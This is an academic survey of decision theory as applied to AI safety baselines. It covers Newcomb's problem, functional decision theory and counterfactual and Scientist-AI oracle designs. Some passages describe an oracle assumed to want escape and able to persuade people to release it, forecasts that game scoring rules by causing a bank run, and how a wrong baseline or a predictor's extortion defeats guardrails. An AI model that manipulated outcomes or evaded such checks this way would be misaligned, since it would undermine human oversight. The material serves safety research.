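1. Suppose she endorses L and is right. If she had denied it, a small miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and her denial correct.
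2. Suppose she denies L but would have been right to endorse it. The world in which she endorses it obeys L and shares our past. If our world obeyed L too, she would have endorsed it here. She did not, so L is false and her denial is correct.
3. So whenever endorsing L would be right, denying it would be right too. Denying it is at least as likely to succeed, and causal decision theory permits her to deny it, however strong her evidence.

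A robot could face a similar problem without any question about physics. Suppose it has to report whether its processor is working, and its program and memory determine the report. If the robot can imagine a different report only as the result of a processor fault, it will conclude that reporting a fault would be truthful, even when the processor is fine. Intervening on a causal graph avoids this. The processor's condition is a cause of the report, so setting the report to "faulty" leaves the processor working and makes the report false. But the robot is then considering a contradictory situation, in which a working processor runs the same program on the same memory and produces a different output.

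### Replies from causal decision theorists

Williamson and Sandgren are willing to accept such contradictions. They suggest adding impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same but the agent acts differently, and keeping the impossibility to a minimum. The scientist would then still be right to endorse L in the world where she does so. Alternatively, they suggest interpreting her bet as about the laws of the actual world, which stay the same when she considers worlds with different laws.

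*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that some assumptions about choice under determinism cannot all be true. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You cannot influence D or H, so supposing that you raise your hand, or that you don't, should not change their probabilities.

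If you suppose that you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H must be at least as probable as D. If you suppose that you don't raise it, D can be true only if H is false, so not-H must be at least as probable as D. The probabilities of H and not-H add up to 1, so the probability of D is at most one half, which contradicts your confidence in D.

Elga also considers the class of theories that evaluate an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. He proves that no such theory both bets correctly on the laws and gives the causal verdict when the payoff depends on the past. The class includes many standard versions of causal decision theory. It also includes evidential decision theory, but supporters of that theory are happy to reject the causal verdict about the past.

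Cian Dorr's theory of counterfactuals offers another solution. It keeps the laws fixed and lets microscopic details of the past vary with the choice, so the scientist endorses L. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* objects that if a good past state accompanies an act without resulting from it, it is hard to see why that state counts in the act's favour. *Decision-making under determinism* adds that the problem returns if the scientist has strong evidence about the past state and has to bet on that state instead.

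Recent replies look for the fault elsewhere. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, argues that the standard formulation neglects how a counterfactual's meaning depends on context, and develops a version that accounts for this. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, challenges Elga's assumption that, in both of his problems, a causal decision theorist must apply the same kind of supposition to the same initial probabilities. *Fixing the Past and the Laws* leans towards saying that there is no fact about what one should do in these cases.

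The dispute does not affect the robot's baseline, because flood damage does not depend on whether a particular theory of physics is true. It matters more for an objective that rewards a system for accurate claims about its own code or hardware, because those facts determine its act.

### Trained systems and their own alternatives

A designer who writes out the graph knows which calculation the planner performs. A trained system usually comes without a graph, so when someone asks what would have happened if it had waited, it could use either an intervention or a learned correlation to answer. Training it to predict the fleet's logs favours the correlation, because waits and storms are correlated in those logs.

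Engineers could distinguish a system that relies on the correlation from one that uses the intervention by changing what causes the waits. Suppose they rewire the controllers so that robots wait on 20% of stormy days and 80% of calm ones, then update the system on the new logs. About 6% of waits now come before a storm. The first system's estimate of the damage from waiting will fall from 5 units to about 0.6, while the second's will stay at 2. Passing this test would not show that a system reasons about interventions in general, because it might have learned the figure of 2 from a few forced waits in its training data.

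If the planner could see the pressure reading, the two calculations would agree, as in the reply to the Dutch-book argument. The philosopher Ellery Eells defended evidential decision theory in a similar way, with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the tickle defense. Critics replied that an agent may not know what produces its choices.

That reply has some force for language models, which predicted their own behaviour poorly in the tests by Blandfort and Pawar. Suppose a chatbot tends to withhold answers from dangerous users because of cues it cannot identify. A safety rule requires it to compare answering an ambiguous request with withholding the answer. If it treats withholding as evidence about the user, it will infer that the user is probably dangerous and would do harm even without the answer. This raises the baseline for expected harm and makes answering look safer than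 it is.

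## Functional decision theory

When the robot considers do(wait), the intervention changes only its own act, so the depot's copy of the planner still returns "deliver" in the robot's model. Functional decision theory (FDT) changes the outputs of the robot's planner and the copy together. Its standard test case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the puzzle in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the following version. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone away.

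An agent that conditions on its choice treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

Box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

It takes box B alone. It would do so with any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

An agent that intervenes on its act leaves the contents of the box as they are. Let p be its probability that box B is full:

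Box B alone: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever p is, so this agent takes both. Because it is easy to predict, it usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. Causal decision theorists tend to answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational agent can't be blamed for meeting the predictor.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) adapt a case from Arif Ahmed that is meant to make that answer harder to accept. Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. His predictions are always right, except that he cannot predict how a certain coin will land. You can buy this coin for $1 and use it to choose a city. You value your life at $1,000. Causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed when comparing your options, so at least one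 city gives you an even chance or better of surviving and is worth at least $500. The coin gives you an even chance but costs $1, so it is worth $499. A causal agent therefore does not buy the coin and dies, while half of those who buy it survive. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that most causal decision theorists do not think their theory gets such cases wrong.

### Intervening on the function

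Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. More than one physical system may compute the same function, and the behaviour of each then "subjunctively depends" on it. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would tell you nothing about the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, so what a scribe writes when copying a calculator's display also depends on the sum.

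The formal rule reuses the do-operator from causal models but applies it to a different variable:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P holds the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The variable inside the do-operator stands for the output of the calculation now in progress. The agent can have a variable for this output without knowing its value, and quining lets the model refer to its own code. Calling the variable F, the graph for Newcomb's problem is:

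```
F (output of the decision function)
 ├──> act ──────────────────────────┐
 └──> prediction ──> box B ─────────┴──> payoff
```

Setting F to "box B alone" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 99% chance of being full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Setting F to "both boxes" gives an expected payoff of $11,000, so the agent takes box B alone.

These figures are the same as under conditioning, but the two methods give different results in the robot's yard. F has an arrow to the robot's act but none to the weather, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. The baseline for waiting is therefore 2 units, as under causal intervention, whereas conditioning gave 5. Similarly, an FDT agent refuses to pay the researcher in the evidential blackmail problem because its output does not influence whether there is a scandal.

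An FDT agent can be 99% sure that box B is full and still leave the $1,000 behind. When it considers taking both boxes, it supposes that its decision function F has a different output, in which case the prediction would have been different too. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this involves any signal travelling back in time.

Functional decision theory also recommends leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. In this version, the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes. The agent compares its options by intervening on its decision function's output for the input "full". If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent takes both boxes with probability q when box B is empty, the expected payoff is $990,000 + $10q for leaving the $1,000 and $10,010 + $990q for taking both.

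MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this kind of reasoning is grounds for rejecting the theory. In his example, you can see a bomb in the left-hand box, and taking that box means burning to death. Taking the empty right-hand box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box, since if your decision function returned "left" there would almost certainly be no bomb. Demski replied in the comments that a choice should be judged by the probabilities that held before anyone saw the bomb, and by that standard an agent that takes the left-hand box nearly always saves $100. This standard is coherent for choosing a policy in advance, but it is of little help to an agent who can already see the bomb. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain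 of each act's outcome should choose the act with the better one.

### The five-and-ten problem with a hand-drawn graph

In the graph for the five-and-ten problem, one arrow runs from F to the note the agent takes, and another runs from the note to the payout. Setting F to 10 gives $10 and setting it to 5 gives $5, so the agent takes the $10. The agent reads the payout from the graph, so no spurious proof can interfere.

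The Replace program in the previous section solved the puzzle just as easily. FDT goes further only when something else in the world computes the same function. Suppose the universe also consults a second program, B(), which another team wrote in another language:

```
U():
    pay out the note that A() takes
    if B() = 10, take back $7
```

If B() computes the same function as A(), the graph needs an arrow from F to B(). Setting F to 10 then yields $3 and setting it to 5 yields $5, so the agent should take the $5. Without the arrow, setting F doesn't change B(), and taking the $10 note yields $5 more. The rule gives a clear answer in both cases, but someone has to decide whether to draw the arrow.

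Slepnev's proof-based agent could in principle find such a connection itself. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted something similar. They first write their rule with an operator called "true", which would turn the agent's probabilities into those for a scenario where a given logical sentence holds. They then say it is unclear how to define this operator, and instead require a graph showing what depends on what. Reading "true" as the logical "if" would bring back the five-and-ten problem. The graph avoids the problem because its author has already worked out the dependencies.

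Causal graphs also come from outside the agent, but there is a developed theory of how to infer them from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no such method for subjunctive dependence and call its absence "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory".

### Reasoning from a mathematical falsehood

If a function returns "deliver" on a given input, it does so by mathematical necessity. It could no more return "wait" on that input than 6288 + 1048 could equal 3159. FDT therefore relies on counterpossibles, conditionals with an impossible "if" part, whenever the agent considers an act it will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of them "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time", where CDT is causal decision theory. Levinstein and Soares concede that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals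 or functional similarity", where counterlogicals are counterpossibles whose "if" part contradicts logic. FDT needs the notion of similarity because most predictors run at best a rough approximation of the agent.

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints, three of which concern these suppositions:

1. Mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime. But they accept whatever follows, contradictions included. If FDT worked that way, taking both boxes would mean that box B was empty, and also that it was full, and also that it contained a round square.
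2. An agent that supposes a false output presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. Arithmetic entails that the output is something else. The agent is then certain of some premises and rejects what they entail, which the laws of probability forbid.
3. A claim about a function is not limited to one time and place. If the agent supposes a different output for this problem, nothing says whether the outputs for other problems stay the same.

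MacAskill argues that the laws of nature depend on mathematics, so the closest world in which a false sum is true might contain no atoms, and therefore no boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The agent also needs only a small class of counterpossibles, those about how predictions of its act would change. The comparison is fair for an agent that has yet to work out its own output, but weaker for one that already has, because mathematicians stop treating a conjecture as open once somebody has settled it.

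Kocurek gives a more developed reply in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He favours causal decision theory but thinks the problem is solvable. Philosophers already have several accounts of counterpossibles. Some rank impossible worlds by how similar they are to ours. Others extend causal graphs with nodes for mathematical facts, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Kocurek treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the words mean. To decide what would follow if F returned "wait", one looks for reasonable reinterpretations of "F" that make "F returned 'wait'" true, and checks what else is true under them.

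This approach also answers Schwarz's second complaint. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not" from the "not" a theorist uses to describe the agent. Under an impossible supposition, the agent may give probability 1 to a sentence that it would write as "A and not A". The theorist's "A and not A" still has probability 0, so the laws of probability hold in the theorist's language.

So the agent's numbers can be coherent without being right. Kocurek accepts that the choice of reasonable reinterpretations depends on context and that the problem "lingers" in this respect. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or rankings bring them the most utility in typical situations. For a safety baseline, the agent would again lack the feedback it needs, because a robot that always delivers never tests the arrows that matter only when F is "wait".

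### Possible suppositions instead

Schwarz asks why the agent should suppose anything impossible when it could suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes one box. Such agents could exist, so this claim is contingent, and a predictor who had studied an agent of that kind would have filled the box.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines deciding with some other function. They reject it because the predictor studied the function that the agent really has. For the prediction to match the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicted its real function had predicted as if that function behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition as before. This objection works against an agent that imagines swapping functions at the last moment, but it is weaker if the agent imagines having had the other function all along,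 since the predictor would then have studied that one. Copies are harder to handle this way. If two manufacturers independently wrote the same planner, supposing that one robot had always had different code gives no reason to suppose that the other did too.

"My decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function or to whichever function I turn out to use. Kocurek thinks the second, contingent reading is right for most people. On that reading, "my algorithm returns 'one box'" is true in some possible circumstances and false in others. The two readings are equivalent only for an agent that is certain it would have the same function even if the output were different. People can seldom inspect their own decision-making well enough to be certain of that, but a program with access to its source code may be. Kocurek's argument therefore helps a person facing Newcomb's problem but not a program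 with that certainty, and programs with access to their source code were the original reason for developing FDT.

Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, would have such an agent forget part of what it knows. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets that it maximizes money and keeps only the fact that it takes the $5 with some probability between 0 and 1. Every such probability is then possible, and a probability of 0 earns the most money. On this view, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten. In general, the agent replaces its function, in every process linked to that function, with a similar one that gives the other output. Chris_Leong does not specify what makes two functions similar enough.

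In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor (2020) considers a robot that reads its source code, A, and then takes act X. A necessarily returns X. One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. The robot then uses the logical "if" while it is still unsure of its act, and remains open to spurious proofs. The other alternative, which Taylor prefers, is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken act Y, its code would have been different, say B, and it would have read B. This is consistent, but it requires a different past in which the programmers wrote B. Taylor adds that this makes the chicken rule unnecessary, because a proof that A returns X no longer prevents the robot from evaluating Y. If it had taken Y, its code would not have been A.

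Demski objected in the comments that a world with different code may also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. It must now imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world containing such an agent might be one where this kind of choice is very rare and going right pays 100. The agent would then go right, for a reason that has nothing to do with its own situation. Taylor agreed that this was a problem, but thought it even stranger to suppose that a program built to pick the best act picks the worse one. Another reader suggested making the smallest possible edit, so that B matches A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of the idea, and said the theory as a whole was not yet worked out.

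For the delivery robot, the baseline would depend on the choice of edit. The engineers might have written a planner that waits because they were building it for a district where half the days are stormy, and there waiting does 5 units of damage. With the smallest edit, the district stays the same and waiting does 2 units. Taylor expects policy-dependent source code to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory, and it gives the evidential answer in the first case.

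### Which processes run the same function

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if its meaning is reversed abroad. The physical facts about the machines don't determine which description is correct, so MacAskill thinks FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of notation.

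The example is less damaging than it looks, because an arrow in the graph does not require the two displays to match. The foreign display would be different if the sum had a different answer, however one reads the minus sign. MacAskill's further objection is harder to answer. He argues that almost any complicated process, such as part of the US economy, can be read as running the agent's function if there is enough freedom in how to translate one process into another. The agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice. Demski replies that other decision theories also have trouble with agents that are physical programs, and that FDT at least addresses the problem.

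Many predictors do not run anything like the agent's function. A predictor might only ask where people come from, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, which MacAskill thinks deprives it of its original motivation. Levinstein and Soares accept this result in a similar case, where the predictor looks only at eye colour. But they also say that if Death reads your location from a reliable appointment book, the book's contents depend on your decision, even if Death knows nothing about how you think. So the dependence can hold even when the predictor does not run the agent's code, and FDT has no general test for which kinds of evidence are enough.

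MacAskill infers that a tiny change in some physical process could turn it from a mere correlate into a predictor, and abruptly reverse FDT's advice. The change can be less abrupt if the agent is unsure whether the prediction depends on its function. If the agent gives this a 1% probability, taking one box adds 0.01 × $980,000 = $9,800 to the expected contents of box B, which is more than the $1,000 it gives up. FDT's advice then changes gradually with the agent's confidence. This assumes that there is a fact about whether the prediction depends on the agent's function.

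Literal copies are easier for engineers to handle, because they know which machines they have loaded with the planner and what the output codes mean. A depot manager who predicts the robot's behavior from long experience is more like the appointment book.

### When others run or forecast the default act

Suppose 100 robots run the same planner on the same inputs, and each must decide whether to cross a park by the same footpath. Ten crossings ruin the path, which does 50 units of damage, and further crossings do no more. The safety rule again allows 2 units more than the baseline. Under causal intervention, each robot compares crossing with waiting, given that the other 99 cross either way. The path is ruined in both cases, so the difference is zero and the rule allows all 100 robots to cross. Under FDT, the baseline is what happens if the planner returns "wait" everywhere it runs. The path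 then survives and the baseline damage is 0, so the rule forbids crossing because 50 units exceeds the limit of 2.

Schwarz suggests getting cooperation another way, by building a causal agent that cares what happens to others. That would not save the path, because the robots already count all the damage to it, whichever robot is responsible. A designer could instead define the default act as the whole fleet waiting. This gives the same answer as FDT and requires a list of the copies but no theory of counterpossibles.

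The list is harder to write if the robots' inputs differ slightly. Suppose each robot's planner also receives its battery level, and five robots are at exactly 71%. Assuming that the planner returns "wait" at 71% does not determine what it returns at 72%, which is an example of Schwarz's third complaint. If its outputs at other levels stay the same, 95 robots still cross, the baseline is 50 again, and the rule permits everything. To avoid this, the designer has to decide that the planner's outputs at neighbouring battery levels change together.

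Forecasts have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the depot covers the yard whenever it expects the robot to wait, which cuts the average damage from waiting from 2 units to 0. Crossing the lawn on a dry day does 3 units of damage. Under causal intervention, whether the rule allows delivery depends on what the robot already expects to do. If it expects to deliver, it infers that the yard is uncovered, and the rule allows delivery. If it expects to wait, it infers that the yard is covered, and the rule forbids delivery. Either way, the robot does what it expected to do. FDT removes the ambiguity because setting F to "wait" also changes the forecast, so the baseline is close to 0 and the robot waits.

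The depot example has a case like the bomb in the left-hand box. Suppose the depot makes a rare mistake and the robot finds the yard uncovered during a storm. Waiting will do 10 units of damage and delivering only 3. If the depot normally covers the yard for any robot that would wait even in these conditions, FDT keeps the baseline near 0, so the rule forbids delivery and the storm ruins the parcel. Over many days this policy may do less damage than delivering, but an operator watching the robot would reasonably think it had malfunctioned.

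Someone who can predict the robot's choice may also try to raise the baseline. Suppose a customer who wants his parcel today will drive a van over the flower beds, doing 5 units of damage, if he predicts that the robot will wait. Under FDT, waiting on an ordinary day leads to 2 + 5 = 7 units of damage and delivering leads to 5, so the rule allows delivery. Under causal intervention, the robot's choice doesn't affect whether the van comes, so delivering does 3 units more damage than waiting whether or not it comes, and the rule forbids delivery.

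FDT is supposed to resist extortion, and it can do so here if the customer threatens only robots that he expects to give in. The graph then needs another arrow to show that the customer's decision to make a threat depends on how the planner would respond to it. If the designer leaves this arrow out, the threat works. With the arrow included, a planner that returned "wait" when threatened would not receive the threat, so the baseline falls back to 2 and the rule forbids delivery.

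## Predictors that model the effect of their own answers

In the previous section, the depot's forecast of the robot's choice changed how much damage waiting would do. An AI system that publishes forecasts can also affect what happens. A system that only answers questions is called an oracle. Its acts are the answers it can give, and the natural default act is to withhold the answer. People consult an oracle to act on its answers, so an accurate forecast has to allow for its own effects.

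### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.9. If the forecast is lower, they stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. Only the forecasts 0.9 and 0.05 are correct once published. A forecast of 0.3, for example, leads to a failure probability of 0.05.

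A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance that it comes true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. They study forecasters who try to maximize their score under a proper scoring rule, which gives an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome.

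One proper scoring rule gives a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected penalty is 0.0475 for publishing 0.05 and 0.09 for publishing 0.9, so the oracle publishes 0.05. If the bank were weaker and failed with probability 0.3 even when depositors stayed calm, the expected penalty would be 0.21 for publishing 0.3 and still 0.09 for publishing 0.9. The oracle would then score better by publishing 0.9 and causing a run, because the outcome is easier to predict when the probability of failure is 0.9 than when it is 0.3.

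The best-scoring forecast may be incorrect. Suppose depositors react gradually, so that a forecast of p makes the bank fail with probability 0.1 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.2, which has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the oracle publishes 0 instead, the bank fails with probability 0.1 and the expected penalty is 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it lies at an extreme such as 0 or 1. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast has limited influence. They prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two possible answers.

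Some questions have no consistent answer. Suppose a regulator rescues the bank whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more, which cuts the failure probability to 0.05. Without a rescue, the bank fails with probability 0.9. A forecast of 0.9 is then too high because it triggers the rescue, while a forecast of 0.05 is too low because it doesn't. The sharp threshold causes the problem, since a fixed point always exists if the regulator's reaction is continuous. For instance, if the regulator stepped in with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of about 0.49 would be consistent.

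### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. They assume the worst about the oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Each question goes through three steps:

1. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some measurable quantity F.
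2. With a small probability, an erasure happens. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule S.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore I · S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle maximizes it by reporting the expected value of F given an erasure. Its answer cannot influence that value, because nobody reads the answer in those episodes. The oracle gains no reward by persuading people to release it, because its answer can persuade them only if they read it, and the reward is then 0. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked causal graphs, one for the real world and one for the world where nobody reads the answer, and only the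 second affects the reward.

Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.2 when there is no forecast. The counterfactual oracle publishes 0.2, depositors stay calm, and the bank fails with probability 0.05. The answer is correct for a world without the forecast but wrong for the real one. *Contest*, a forum post that offered prizes for good questions to ask such oracles, accepts this error for the sake of safety.

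Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the company earned a fixed amount. When investors read the forecast, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for the ones investors read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 after an erasure earned 7.8 when investors read a forecast of 6, and the only forecast that would have been correct once investors read it was 10.5.

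A prediction of what would happen if nobody read it can still be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prompt them to prevent those risks. In the regulator's case, no published forecast is consistent, but the counterfactual oracle has a definite answer. If the regulator would do nothing without a forecast, that answer is 0.9, and the regulator rescues the bank after reading it.

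Erasures must sometimes happen. Without them, every answer would score zero, so the scores would not favor accurate ones, and the expected value given an erasure would be undefined (0/0). If the designers instead scored answers that people had read, the outcomes would include the effects of those answers. An erasure is a form of exploration in which the designers try the default act at random. However, with an erasure probability of 1%, an oracle that answers one question a day receives only about four scores a year. If an erased answer contained a warning, nobody sees it. Some questions also require a test, such as whether a medical treatment will work. Asking this is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased.

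*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system plans with, so no real answers have to be erased. But the answer can be only as accurate as the model's predictions of what people would do without it, and there is no data from real erasures to correct those predictions.

Even if an oracle's answer is really erased, another oracle's answer can have the same effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle may expect people to read the second one's answer. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think operators would be likely to ask again in other words. They also show that having several counterfactual oracles can bring the fixed points back. Suppose two newspapers each use one to forecast the bank's failure. If the first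 publishes 0.9, depositors will run even if the second's answer is erased, so the second also answers 0.9. Both could equally well answer 0.05. Having the oracles predict a world where oracles are impossible would avoid this, but Rubi and Johannes say that nobody knows how to train a system to do that.

### Assuming that the answer has no influence

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. It learns from a fixed dataset how probable different theories are, and averages over them to answer questions. To avoid self-fulfilling answers, a user can ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence, for example because somebody deleted it at once. The deletion is hypothetical, so nobody has to carry it out.

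If this premise contradicts what the system has learned, any answer satisfies the training objective, which is the 0/0 problem. Bengio and colleagues see this as a safety problem as well as a mathematical one, since a system that can choose between answers without penalty could use the choice to steer events. They want each question to have a single correct answer, so they suggest rejecting questions with impossible premises and, especially if harm could result, those with very improbable ones. A second copy of the system could check whether revealing an answer would be harmful.

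A premise with a small positive probability can mislead the oracle, as cosmic rays misled the self-driving car. If the only forecast that nobody read came in a month when a cyberattack shut down the financial system, the oracle will infer another attack and predict that the bank will fail. Rejecting improbable premises would prevent this error, but it would also reject the question meant to keep the oracle from influencing events. Erasing forecasts at random would make the premise less unusual and break its link with attacks, but it has the drawback already described.

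### Treating the answer as an intervention

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the Scientist AI differently, with a predictor that models what would happen if people did see the answer. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, so it can predict how depositors would react to a forecast of 0.9 without inferring what would lead to that forecast.

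Let Q(y | x) be the predictor's probability for y given x, and let Q̃(y | x) be the answer that the system releases. An answer q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Both 0.9 and 0.05 satisfy this equation for the bank run, but no value satisfies it in the regulator's case. A separate program called the scaffold, not the predictor, decides what to release according to explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it may choose the consistent answer with the lowest predicted harm, which is 0.05 for the bank.

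If there is no consistent answer, the scaffold can publish one that comes close to satisfying the equation. In the regulator's case, a forecast of 0.50 triggers the rescue and is wrong by 0.45, while a forecast of 0.49 does not trigger it and is wrong by 0.41. If forecasts have two decimal places, the scaffold would publish 0.49, and the bank would probably fail.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which compares releasing the answer with withholding it. Let H be a harmful event chosen by the designers and c the context. The guardrail calculates

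Δ = max{0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))}

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of a probability p. If Δ is at least α, a threshold the designers set, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose H is the bank's failure and α is 0.5. Without a forecast, the probability of failure is 0.2, which is −1.39 in log-odds. Publishing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the log-odds to 2.20, so Δ is 3.58 and the guardrail withholds that forecast. Publishing a forecast of 0.05 would make failure less likely, so Δ is 0 and the guardrail allows that forecast.

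This is the robot's rule with silence as the default act, and a wrong baseline disables it in the same way. If the predictor believed the bank would fail with probability 0.85 without a forecast, Δ for publishing 0.9 would be only 0.46, and the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues assume withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The regulator's case is one of these. If the regulator does nothing without a forecast, the bank is in as much danger as after a forecast of 0.49, so the guardrail allows 0.49.

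### Requirements and assumptions of the 2026 design

The safety argument places several requirements on the system:

- Each training record must be either a direct fact, such as a measurement, or a report that somebody said something. The predictor may learn that a newspaper called the bank safe, but has to infer whether it is safe.
- The training objective must have a single optimum, the Bayesian posterior, which consists of the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset.
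- Training must not reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- The predictor must learn to answer questions about interventions on its own released answers, and no learning signal may pass back through those answers.
- Future events must follow causal mechanisms that also operated in the past, so that past data can inform predictions about them.
- Training must give enough weight to questions about harm, and people must be able to audit every choice the scaffold makes.

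The requirement about causal mechanisms matters most for acts that were not taken. The predictor may never have seen this bank go without a forecast, but it can use what it has learned about depositors elsewhere. That works only to the extent that this bank's depositors behave like those depositors.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm too far above their level under constant silence. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to miss the danger in 100 turns with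 each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small because it does assume independence. A single false belief about what happens when the chatbot's reply is withheld could make the guardrail misjudge all 10,000 turns. If the false belief came from the data, the ideal posterior would contain it too, and the theorem would not cover the resulting harm.

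The paper specifies how the training records should be labelled but gives no complete algorithm for labelling them. It assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior, which is generally too hard to compute exactly. It also assumes that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

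### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that an answer about a world where nobody reads it describes the wrong world for someone who does. But letting the oracle choose between several consistent answers gives it a way to influence events. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so its answer can still influence events but the oracle doesn't choose it.

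Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set C, and let f(∅) be its probability if the oracle declines to answer. Heitzig calls a set strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

A reader can then narrow the reported set to any part of it and act on that part, and the resulting probability will still be in the set. Every probability in the set would result from some such reading. Heitzig proves that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and the oracle reports that set.

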